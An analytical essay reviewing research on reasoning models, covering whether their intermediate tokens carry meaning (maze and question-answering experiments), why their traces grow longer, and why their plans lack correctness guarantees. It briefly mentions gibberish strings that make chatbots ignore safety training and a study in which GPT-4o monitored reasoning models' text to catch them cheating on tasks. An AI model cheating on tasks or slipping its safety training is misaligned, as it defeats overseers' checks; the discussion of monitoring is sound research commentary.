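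The researchers wrote a validator that replays each trace. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, opens a cell that is not next to the last one closed, closes a cell that is not on the list, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace that leads to a path other than the model's answer.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes without loops. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. Another model, trained on cave-like mazes with loops, solved 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, and 81.1% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. The paper concludes that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct answer, because if it did, every correct answer would have one.

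That is a demanding standard, because one wrong line makes a whole trace invalid. In a further experiment, the model trained on 50,000 mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. At about five tokens per line, that is roughly one error in every few thousand lines, so correct answers and valid traces were fairly closely connected. The connection weakened on harder mazes. With traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the correct answers had valid traces. The model generalized badly, as Kambhampati had predicted in 2024.

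The better evidence of unfaithfulness comes from the model trained on loop-free mazes. In about 8% of its responses, the trace obeyed the rules of the search, but the answer was not the path the search had found.

### Records from the wrong maze

The researchers then shuffled the traces, so each maze kept its correct path but got the search record from another maze with a different start and goal. The table shows how often models trained on loop-free mazes found a valid path. Wilson's algorithm generated the training mazes. The next two test sets are also loop-free, and the last two are cave-like.

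| Text before the answer in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trace from another maze | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

The model in the bottom row produced no valid traces, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces and far better than the model trained on answers alone. The difference between training on shuffled and correct traces was larger for cave-like mazes. The model trained on shuffled, irrelevant traces solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, against 56.2% for the model trained on correct ones. Repeating the experiment with different starting parameters and a different shuffle gave much the same result.

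DeepSeek-style reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces valid either. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on caves with correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corresponding model for loop-free mazes, that share rose by about one percentage point. The reward depends only on the answer, so this training can make the traces less meaningful if doing so produces more correct answers.

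These results show that a model can benefit from writing text unrelated to its problem, but they don't show why. Writing more tokens gives a model more steps in which to compute, and training on any A* trace may teach it something about mazes in general. Replacing the traces with equally long strings of dots would help to separate these two explanations, because dots provide the extra steps but no information about mazes.

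Under either explanation, the correct path did not come from the trace, which described a different maze. The model must have computed it from the maze in its prompt, in a way the text doesn't show. After reinforcement learning, the model with shuffled traces solved 99.5% of new Wilson mazes, and there are far too many such mazes for it to have stored the answers. The experiment was meant to show that the text is meaningless, but this result is good evidence of computation behind it. The model's method was narrower than A*, since it still solved only 14.4% of the Drunkard's Walk mazes.

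The model trained on correct traces may still use their meaning, even though another model manages without meaningful text. One of the paper's results suggests that the content did matter when it was reliable. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, and it recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. The critics infer that models need consistent text rather than correct text. Another explanation is that a model uses its trace when traces are usually right and finds another method when they are always wrong, so a mixture is the worst case.

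### Wrong facts before right answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test on pretrained models, in ordinary language. Each question came with a passage, and the intermediate text named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. One question asked who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked at Haigazian University. The correct intermediate text quoted that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For a second version of the training set, the researchers chose a wrong question type and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. A Llama model trained on that version cited a job at an air force college in 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

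The table gives the share of correct answers on three sets of questions. CoTemp contains questions about overlapping dates, like the one above, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reasoning exercises.

| Questions and model | Trained on answers only | With correct text | With wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
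| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

The models did better with wrong intermediate text than with correct text in three of the seven comparisons, and worse in four. This supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct text doesn't always help more, but it doesn't show that content is irrelevant. In most rows, the models did as well or better with no intermediate text, so these tasks are poorly suited to finding out why such text helps. The only large benefit came with the Qwen model on MARCO, where correct text helped more than wrong text.

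It is also unclear how wrong the models' own text was. On CoTemp, the two small models trained on wrong facts still quoted the right fact in 57% and 74% of cases, by the study's own measure. Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant link between correct text and correct answers in these models and conclude that the two are independent, but failing to detect a link does not establish independence.

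In the study, 100 people also rated four kinds of intermediate text, with 25 people for each kind. On measures such as whether they could follow the steps, R1's text scored between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5, and the short correct text scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Yet for three of four models, training on R1's text produced the most accurate answers. Text that helps a model is evidently not always text that people like to read. The low ratings don't show that R1's text is meaningless, though, because text can be tiring to read and still mean something.

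### From small models to large ones

The critics describe their maze models as something like the "model organisms" of biology, where researchers study fruit flies to learn about processes that are hard to observe in people. Their inference runs roughly as follows:

1. In R1 and similar models, nobody can check whether the intermediate text is valid or see all of the training data.
2. In the maze models, researchers can check every line and control everything the model has seen.
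3. Those models can give correct answers after invalid text, and can learn as well from irrelevant text as from correct text.
4. Large models have the same basic design, and their training also rewards only the answer.
5. So nobody should assume that a large model's text means what it appears to mean.

This argument gives us a sound reason to ask for evidence before trusting the text. It gives much less support to the claim that R1's text is meaningless, because the models differ in ways that could matter. R1's base model had learned how people use words like "so" and "unless" from a huge amount of writing, whereas the maze models learned every symbol from the traces alone. The researchers also deliberately broke the link between text and problem, while DeepSeek's training allows R1 to keep that link wherever it helps.

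An appendix to *Beyond Semantics* reports fine-tuning a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on the same task, with the A* traces written in English sentences. This is a fair test of whether the inference carries over.

| Text before the answer in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
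| Correct trace | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Trace from another maze | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper calls these results largely consistent with those of the small models, because models trained on irrelevant traces still did much better than the untrained model. But training on answers alone brought the same improvement. Correct traces beat irrelevant ones on all five test sets, and irrelevant traces did worse than answers alone on four. On the depth-first mazes, correct traces cut the failure rate from 21.8% to 0.7%. Every correct answer on the three loop-free sets also came with a fully valid trace.

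This is a single preliminary experiment, and the researchers suspect that Qwen had been trained on mazes before. But the eight-billion-parameter model in the question-answering study also did worst with wrong text, though the margin was small enough to be chance. The critics' most striking result comes from models trained from scratch, and their own tests on larger pretrained models suggest the opposite.

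Kambhampati and colleagues cite other supporting work. For example, Dacheng Li and colleagues trained a smaller language model on worked solutions full of incorrect mathematical operations and still saw large improvements over the base model. This shows that much of the benefit survives errors in the content, a weaker result than finding that correct and incorrect solutions work equally well.

### Why the text gets longer

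DeepSeek treated the growth of R1-Zero's intermediate text as a sign that the model was learning to think longer about hard problems. Critics reply that the reward itself encourages length, and *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the Arizona group, gives the arithmetic behind this reply.

DeepSeek's method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, *A*, and divides it by the number of tokens in the attempt, *L*, so each token gets a weight of *A*/*L*. In the earlier example, four of 16 attempts are correct, so a wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.6. Each token gets a penalty of 0.003 if the wrong attempt is 200 tokens long, but only 0.0003 if it is 2,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also encourages short correct answers more than long ones.

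Samineni and colleagues looked for this pattern while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown. Wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly. When the researchers trained the model only on its correct attempts, lengths stayed roughly level. Length can therefore grow for causes unrelated to reasoning, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of thought. But the division by length explains long wrong answers much better than long correct ones, because it should make correct answers shorter. Zichen Liu and colleagues had already proposed a version of the method without this division. Training otherwise identical models with each version would show how much of the growth in a model like R1-Zero comes from the division.

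Samineni and colleagues also tested the critics' comparison of DeepSeek's method with fine-tuning on filtered attempts. They used a version of fine-tuning that also makes rejected attempts less likely. On grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% with DeepSeek's method and 83.7% with this fine-tuning. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with DeepSeek's method and 65.9% with this fine-tuning. It scored only 53.6% when fine-tuned on accepted attempts alone, so training on rejected attempts evidently helped here too.

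Experiments with the maze models test more directly whether trace length tracks difficulty. On familiar mazes, trace length and difficulty ranked problems almost identically (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). On cave-like mazes, the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also removed the walls around the start and goal, which makes the problem trivial, but the model solved only 5 of 100 such problems and often kept generating tokens until it reached its length limit. For these models, a long trace indicated an unfamiliar problem more than a hard one.

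### The prompt-augmentation account

If the text isn't a record of reasoning, the critics need some other explanation of why it helps. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that it works like an addition to the prompt. They write the idea as an inequality:

Pr(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > Pr(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

Here *T* is the task as the user states it, and *PA* is the prompt augmentation, extra text placed after the task. LLM(*x*) is the model's output given *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves the task. The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text than without it. A reasoning model has learned to supply this text itself. In the critics' notation, it has learned a function *PA* = f(*T*, LLM), which picks a useful augmentation for each task and depends on the model as well as the task.

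Any string that raises the probability satisfies the inequality, whether or not a reader can understand it. It could be a proof, a mixture of languages or gibberish. Researchers have already found strings that look like gibberish and make chatbots ignore their safety training. Kambhampati and colleagues add that R1-Zero became less accurate when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared generating intermediate tokens to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words you use hardly matter.

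However, the inequality also holds when the extra text is a flawless chain of reasoning. For the three-block problem, "blue is on orange, so move blue first" would raise the probability of a correct plan, and the most obvious explanation would be that the sentence is true and relevant. The account restates the undisputed fact that intermediate tokens help, without explaining why. It becomes an explanation only with the critics' further suggestion that the text brings an unfamiliar problem closer to what the model saw in training. That suggestion could be tested, because if it is right, useful text should make a problem measurably more like the training problems, and text that does this should help even when it is false.

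### Text that a model uses

*State over Tokens* (2025) accepts much of what the critics say about reading the text but argues that the model still uses it. A language model begins each new token afresh, with the text so far as its only lasting record, so a process that takes many steps must keep its results in the text. The paper distinguishes the tokens' role in carrying these results from their meaning when read as English, which may be misleading.

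Kambhampati and colleagues use the same fact to argue the opposite. They say that "aha" in R1's output can't mark a sudden change of internal state, because the model has no such state and the only difference at its next step is one more word of context. But if the text holds the process's state, adding a word changes that state. Experiments are needed to show whether "aha" marks a useful change.

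Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 theoretical result supporting the idea that some problems require intermediate tokens. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that transformers that write such tokens can solve a strictly larger class of problems than those that answer at once. This undermines one of Kambhampati's arguments in Quanta Magazine, that describing each step would be much harder for a model than guessing the solution, because for some problems guessing is harder. But Merrill agrees with the critics on the main point. He told the magazine that there is no guarantee a chain of thought has to be meaningful, and he co-wrote a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace readable steps.

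*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) shows that some parts of a model's written reasoning can matter more than others. In its experiments, removing everything except numbers and symbols from the working for arithmetic and similar problems made little difference to accuracy. The models needed the intermediate results but could do without most of the surrounding English. They could even do without written numbers when special tokens stored the same values, although this worked less well when the values were large. A reader could have learned a good deal about how the model reached its answer from the numbers alone.

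Studies of larger models also find that some steps affect the answer and others barely do. Quanta Magazine describes work from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt accuracy. Still, a large share of the steps did have an effect. According to Samineni and colleagues, *Thought Anchors*, by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, identified particular sentences that were pivotal for reaching the right answer.

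*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) examined 15,282 responses from 15 open models with three to nine billion parameters. The study used GPT-4o to label strategies in the text, such as correcting an earlier step, and then compared the accuracy of responses with and without each strategy. Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21 to 55% of responses, versus 3 to 15% for the other models.

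Harder questions may prompt both more self-correction and more mistakes, so the researchers also compared eight attempts at the same question. When a small reasoning model corrected itself, its attempts were about 27 percentage points more accurate than when it didn't. Attempts that tested alternatives were only 5 points more accurate, and expressing doubt made almost no difference. So some of what looks like careful thought is associated with success, and some appears to be style. These are correlations, and the labelling model had access to the right answers, which may have influenced its labels. The comparison still partly answers the critics' complaint that such studies pick out familiar phrases without connecting them to results. Frontier models also use recognizable strategies, as Gemini does on disguised planning problems.

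Kambhampati and colleagues describe a recent experiment by the Arizona group in which people who couldn't check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw the intermediate tokens or a summary of them, whether or not the answer was correct. That is a good reason not to present the tokens to users as a justification. The critics also advise against depending on them to monitor models for dangerous behaviour. The case for this is weaker, because monitoring can work if the text often reveals such behaviour, even if it isn't a complete and faithful report. Nyandwi and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which GPT-4o read the intermediate text of stronger reasoning models and effectively detected when they cheated on tasks, which it could not have done if the text had been meaningless.

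### A claim that planning would not refute

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude only that intermediate tokens "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning". One example is enough to prove this, and the maze model with shuffled traces is such an example. No result about R1 or its successors can now overturn the conclusion, but because it requires only one example, it is little evidence about whether those models' tokens have meaning.

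A more important claim would be that the content of a large model's text generally plays no part in producing its answers. The most direct way to test this is to change the text while the model is answering. In the three-block problem, a researcher could insert the false statement that red is on orange and let the model continue. If the model then starts by moving red, the content is guiding the plan, whereas a correct plan would show that the inserted statement had no effect. Repeating this with enough problems and kinds of edit would measure how much of the text influences the answers. Existing results suggest that a substantial share does, but well short of all of it.

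This reformulation is substantive by the standard set out earlier. The group predicted that irrelevant traces would train a model about as well as correct ones, which many people would have thought unlikely, and the prediction held in small models. The reformulation withdraws none of the five original commitments, but it doesn't help defend them either, because a model could solve every disguised Blocksworld problem through a thorough search in its internal activations and still write text that misdescribes the search.

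So the finding can't support Kambhampati's July 2026 hypothesis that the models mostly retrieve. If anything, the maze model makes that hypothesis harder to defend, because it solved nearly all of the new loop-free mazes while its intermediate tokens described different ones.

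## Accuracy without a guarantee of correctness

Someone who intends to act on a reasoning model's plan mainly needs to know whether the plan works, whatever the model's intermediate tokens mean. The critics' remaining claim is that reasoning models can't guarantee that their plans work. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that o1-preview, though more accurate than earlier models, "still fails to provide any correctness guarantees". In planning terms, it isn't sound, because nothing in how it works prevents it from producing an invalid plan.

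This objection predates o1. The group had designed LLM-Modulo to supply the missing guarantee, and in April 2024 *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) criticized recent methods of planning with language models for abandoning both soundness and completeness. But the objection mattered less then, because GPT-4's scores were low enough to show that something was wrong. It solved about a third of the plain Blocksworld problems and almost none of the disguised ones. At that point, the guarantee was an advantage of LLM-Modulo. Once o1-preview had solved nearly all of the plain problems, the lack of a guarantee became the main objection to the model itself. "High accuracies are not sufficient", Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that October, especially when the system is an opaque black box.

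### Accuracy, confidence, soundness and completeness

Accuracy is the share of a given set of problems that a system solves, so it can change when the problems change. Calibration is how closely the system's confidence matches its rate of success. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the plans it rates as 90% certain will work. A model can be well calibrated but not very accurate, as long as it has low confidence in its invalid plans. Soundness and completeness are claims about every problem the system could receive. A single invalid plan shows that a system is unsound, no matter how many valid plans it has produced.

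High accuracy on individual actions does not guarantee a correct plan, especially a long one. Suppose a model gets each action right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong action ruins the plan. A 200-step plan is then valid with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, and a 1,000-step plan with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 99% of its 1,000-step plans to be valid, the model could make only about one error per 100,000 actions. Real errors are probably not independent. A model that corrects its errors will do better on long plans than this, while one that applies a rule incorrectly may fail on every plan that involves the rule, even short ones.

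The same model performs much better with a verifier. If each attempt at the 1,000-step plan has a 37% chance of being valid, ten independent attempts will include a valid one about 99% of the time, and the verifier will accept only valid plans. The other roughly 1% of the time, the system outputs no plan.

Testing alone can't establish soundness. If a model solved all 600 PlanBench problems, its failure rate on new problems could still be one in 200, at the usual 95% confidence level.

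No system, with or without a language model, can be sound and still answer every possible planning problem. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves this for a very general kind of planning problem, in which arbitrary programs determine the result of each move. If a deterministic system never makes a false claim, and people can take that for granted, there is some problem to which it answers "don't know" even though a short proof shows that no plan exists. The paper's proof is related to the fact that no method can decide, for every computer program, whether it will halt. It doesn't apply to Blocksworld, which has a finite number of states, so a planner with enough time and memory can settle every case.

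### Problems that have no solution

A sound system must not output a plan when none exists. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 of the small Blocksworld problems and made each goal impossible by adding a requirement that one block be on another. o1-preview correctly identified 27% of the problems as impossible, gave a full plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19%. The researchers counted empty plans as wrong because doing nothing is correct only when the goal already holds. With random strings as names, o1-preview identified 16% of the problems as impossible and gave full plans for 79%.

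These cases were easy because a solver can spot them by reading the goal, without search. In Blocksworld the hand can turn any possible arrangement into any other, so a goal is impossible only if it contradicts itself, for example by putting two blocks directly on top of the same one.

Still, earlier models had almost never recognised an impossible problem, so 27% was an improvement. But o1-preview also made a new kind of mistake, calling 11.5% of the solvable problems with random names impossible, though it never did this with the plain ones. It also gave justifications for some of its impossible plans. One was that a goal condition should count because it had been true at some point in the plan. Another was that block *a* was "on" block *c* because *a* was on *b* and *b* was on *c*. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, worried that such justifications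 could persuade naive users to trust a bad plan.

Newer reasoning models do far better, at least on some kinds of problem. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested models on 1,000 everyday planning problems written in Bangla, of which 256 had no solution. In one, a student has to print her exam admission card, which takes 10 minutes at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then travel for 25 minutes. She can get there in time if the gates close at 8:45, but not if they close at 8:30. The researchers made most of the impossible problems narrowly impossible, for instance by requiring 187 units when only 186 were available.

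Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) got very different results the same month in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, which used five planning domains described in English. The table compares both studies with the o1 results.

| Model | Problems | Unsolvable problems recognised | Solvable problems wrongly called unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Blocksworld | 27% | 0% |
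| o1-preview | Blocksworld, random strings as names | 16% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions | Five planning domains | 8.9% | under 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | Everyday planning in Bangla | 64.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking on | Everyday planning in Bangla | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Everyday planning in Bangla | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Everyday planning in Bangla | 99.6% | 0.8% |

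The 8.9% figure comes from a study published in October 2026, but it is weak evidence about the models of that year. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without reasoning training because they wanted to test prompting methods that other researchers had devised for such models. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, they recognised that a task was impossible only 22 times, and 13 of those involved the same task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball.

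The last column matters as much as the one before it, because a program that called every problem unsolvable would catch every impossible one. Qwen3.5-27B partly behaved this way with thinking off. With thinking on, it caught more of the impossible problems, rejected far fewer of the solvable ones, and gave the correct plan for 76.9% of the solvable problems instead of 19.5%. The parameters were identical in both settings, so the intermediate tokens accounted for most of the model's performance here.

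A model can also answer "unsolvable" when it gives up on a problem. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 could solve small problems about preferences and recognise which of them had no solution. On problems three times as large, which it could no longer solve, its verdicts depended on how hard the problem seemed. o1-preview's 11.5% error rate fits that pattern, because it appeared only on the harder, obfuscated problems. GPT-6 Luna fits it less well. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 96.0% on the easy ones to 69.0% on the hard ones, but most of its errors were wrong plans, and it seldom declared a solvable problem impossible.

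So the finding about o1-preview no longer describes reasoning models in general, although GPT-6.1 Sol still made a few mistakes, so it is still unsound. The two sets of problems are also quite different. An appointment that can't fit between two times involves a conflict among stated quantities, whereas showing that a Sokoban puzzle has no solution may take an exhaustive search of the possible moves. None of these studies gave a 2026 reasoning model the 100 impossible Blocksworld problems that o1-preview failed, although that experiment would be inexpensive.

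The critics' remedy, LLM-Modulo, also has trouble with unsolvable problems. VAL can reject an invalid plan, but it can't confirm that no valid plan exists. Given an impossible problem, an LLM-Modulo system will keep proposing and rejecting plans until its budget runs out, and the user won't know whether the problem was impossible or just hard. Valmeekam and colleagues themselves give the example of a security analyst who wants to certify that no sequence of actions would let an attacker into a network. That requires a complete search or a checkable proof of unsolvability, which planning researchers know how to produce.

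### o1 with a verifier

In their October 2024 preprint, Valmeekam and colleagues put o1 into an LLM-Modulo loop and called the result LRM-Modulo. To limit spending, they stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the score levelled off or the cost grew too high. The table shows o1-preview's results on the hardest problems in the study, with costs given for the whole set.

| Problems | Alone | Cost | With verifier | Rounds | Cost |
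|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 Blocksworld, plans of 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% | $52 | 98.2% | 7 | $139 |
| 55 Sokoban | 12.7% | $43 | 43.6% | 7 | $203 |
| 50 graph colouring, 20 points each | 64% | $27 | 94% | 10 | $56 |
| 180 travel planning | 10% | $68 | 65% | 10 | $432 |
| 200 trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | $131 | 15.5% | 4 | $535 |

The verifier raised the total cost but not always the cost per working plan. On Blocksworld, o1-preview alone solved 26 problems at about $2.00 each, and with the verifier it solved 108 at about $1.29 each. Working travel plans cost about $3.80 each without the verifier and $3.70 with it. The cost of each Sokoban solution rose from about $6.10 to about $8.50.

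Part of the improvement must come from having more attempts. If o1-preview had a 23.6% chance of solving each hard Blocksworld problem and made seven independent attempts, it would solve 1 − 0.764⁷ of them on average, or about 85%. This is an upper limit, because if some problems are easier than others, some of the repeated attempts go to problems the model would have solved anyway. The problems did differ in difficulty, since most of o1-preview's unaided successes were on plans shorter than 28 steps. The actual result was 98.2%, so the verifier's feedback seems to have helped more than repetition alone would have.

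This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that 23.6% is close to the model's true average. With a sample of 110 problems, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, but even if the true average were 31.5%, the limit would be only about 93%. The experiment did not include the obvious comparison, in which o1-preview would get seven fresh attempts and the verifier would only accept or reject each one.

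The same calculation is less conclusive for the other problems. On Sokoban, independent attempts could have reached at most 61%, well above o1-preview's 43.6%, so repetition alone could explain the gain. On travel planning the limit is 65%, almost exactly the observed score. The smaller o1-mini's travel planning results are stronger evidence that the gain came from more than repetition. It solved 1.7% of the problems alone and 41.1% after ten rounds, while independent attempts at that rate would have reached at most 16%. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how the models use the criticism, because OpenAI hides the intermediate tokens.

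The LRM-Modulo results also make it harder for critics to discount the model's own contribution. On 108 of the 110 hard Blocksworld problems, o1-preview eventually wrote a valid plan of at least 20 steps. An outside verifier identified errors in its earlier attempts but wrote none of the plans. Kambhampati and colleagues call reasoning models "better generators", meaning that a larger share of their guesses are correct. That is accurate, but a system that can guess a correct 30-step plan within a few attempts is doing most of what people mean by planning.

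### What a plan cost in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues paid $42.12 per 100 problems for o1-preview and $3.69 for o1-mini, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent $1,897.55 on o1 within a week of its release. OpenAI charged for the hidden intermediate tokens as well as the answer, and users could not control how many the model generated. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at practically no cost and took 0.12 seconds per problem in the October tests, so it was 340 to 930 times as fast as o1-preview. That is less than three orders of magnitude, though the researchers call it "many orders of magnitude".

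A cheap model with a verifier could sometimes beat an expensive model without one. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, o1-mini reached 94% for $2.70, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini reached 97% for $2.48 when it had up to 50 rounds with a verifier. This works only if the weaker model has a reasonable chance of guessing right. On the hard Blocksworld problems, o1-mini with a verifier did not exceed 10%.

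By April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues were reporting that DeepSeek R1 solved about as many of the plain problems as o1-preview at a twentieth of the price, $2.07 per 100 problems. GPT-4 was slightly cheaper per attempt but solved only about a third of the problems, so each working plan from R1 cost less than half as much as one from GPT-4. The o1-preview prices therefore reflect late 2024 and are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

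The cost comparison with Fast Downward has held up better, because Fast Downward costs almost nothing to run and no price cut will make a language model cheaper than that. But it needs a PDDL description, which an expert may need hours or days to write for a new domain. The planner is cheaper when the description already exists or when many problems share it.

### Programs that carry the guarantee

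LLM-Modulo calls the model again for every problem and every failed attempt. In *Thought of Search*, Katz and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer calls. The model writes two short functions for a whole family of problems. A successor function lists the states a single move can lead to, and a goal test checks whether a state is a solution. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these functions to solve each problem without calling the model again. With this method, they solved every instance of four kinds of problem after only a few calls to the model. The methods they compared it with, some of which call the model at every step of a search, needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer instances.

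Cao, Katz and colleagues use the Game of 24 in *Automating Thought of Search* to explain when such a program is trustworthy. A move combines two of the remaining numbers by arithmetic, so the state [6, 4] can lead to [24], [2] or [−2], among others. A successor function that leaves out [24] is incomplete, and the search may miss a solution. One that turns [1, 1, 4, 6] into [6, 5] is unsound, because a single move can't reduce four numbers to two. A goal test that accepts [24, 1] is also unsound, since one number is left over. If both functions are sound, every solution the search finds is valid. If they are also complete, a breadth-first search that runs out of states shows that no solution exists, which LLM-Modulo can't show.

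In the original method, a human expert found the mistakes in the model's code. Cao and colleagues replaced the expert with automatic tests that returned a concrete example of each error for the model to correct. In each of five domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, most of the models they tested wrote code that solved every problem in at least one of five trials. These were vanilla models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Models of that generation did very poorly at Sokoban when they had to write the plans themselves; Llama 3.1 405B solved none of the 55 puzzles in the o1 study. Passing some tests doesn't prove that code is sound, so Cao and colleagues still validated every solution.

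A model can also write a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. This is safer because the planner still generates the legal moves and tests for the goal. A bad heuristic slows the search or leaves it stuck, but it can't make the planner output an invalid plan.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for heuristics good enough to make search unnecessary. With such a heuristic, a program can always move to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate until it reaches the goal. Whenever a heuristic failed on a small training problem, they showed the model the state where the program got stuck.

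One example comes from Blocksworld. Block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The model's first heuristic gave the start state an estimate of 4, two actions for each misplaced block. It accounted for the blocks being in each other's way only after the hand had lifted one of them, so every possible first move raised the estimate to 5, and the program stopped. The corrected heuristic detected the conflict at the start and gave an estimate of 6, so picking up either block now lowered the estimate.

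The final heuristics solved an average of 623 out of 900 larger problems from ten domains, with a limit of five minutes per problem. FF, a widely used heuristic written by planning researchers, solved 298 with a full search. The model needed an average of only 3.4 attempts per domain. Pereira and colleagues checked the heuristics only on the training problems and could not guarantee that they would work on larger ones, but the program got stuck just once in 2,700 test runs. The other failures were due to the time limit. The program might fail to find a plan, but any plan it found would work. That risk is often acceptable. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), which also had models write planning programs, similarly found that soundness was important for performance but completeness was not always necessary.

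With these methods, the guarantee of correctness comes from a program or a checker rather than the model. Mathematicians do the same when they have a model write a proof in a formal language and then verify it with a proof checker such as Lean. Pereira and colleagues suggest that theorem provers might eventually prove that a heuristic works for every problem in a domain.

### The description can be wrong

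A verifier compares a plan with a formal description of the problem, so its guarantee is only as good as that description. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) shows how this guarantee can fail. The researchers gave a language model a loose English account of a task, without stating preconditions or effects, and had it write the formal description in PDDL. Fast Downward then found a plan, which the researchers ran in a separate simulation of the real task.

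The system solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%), whereas the same model solved 79 (74.5%) when it wrote the plans directly with a chain-of-thought prompt. In two cases the system found no plan. In the other nine, it produced a plan that failed in the simulation. Fast Downward is a sound planner, and its plans were presumably correct for the descriptions it received, but some of those descriptions omitted rules of the task, such as that the robot can't take a ring from underneath another ring. (A model also translated each plan into the simulation's format, and this step may account for one or two of the failures.)

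Much of the protection against such mistakes came from another language model, which read each plan alongside the English description and flagged anything that looked wrong. When Laule and colleagues removed this reviewer, failed plans rose from 9 to 28. The reviewer can't guarantee that a plan is correct, but it was useful because it could compare the plan with the meaning of the task description, while VAL and Fast Downward can only work with what someone has already formalised.

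Most everyday planning has the same difficulty, only worse. Nobody has a correct formal model of a wedding, a house move or a research project. A verifier can confirm that an itinerary stays within budget and that its scheduled flights connect, but the airline may still cancel one. LLM-Modulo's guarantee covers only the constraints that someone has written down.

### What the missing guarantee shows

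The claim is true. A reasoning model can output an invalid plan, and none of the results above suggests that more training will make that impossible. The lack of a guarantee matters to anyone who wants to act on the plans without checking them first. Valmeekam and colleagues are particularly concerned about safety-critical settings and those in which a mistake can't be undone, like a bad push in Sokoban.

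Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had models act one step at a time and ended each attempt at the first illegal action. About two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended this way. Having the same model review each proposed action made almost no difference, so the researchers recommend a sound validator that blocks illegal actions before they take effect. Their models were old and a newer one would make fewer such errors, but a validator is still an easy safeguard wherever the rules are formally specified.

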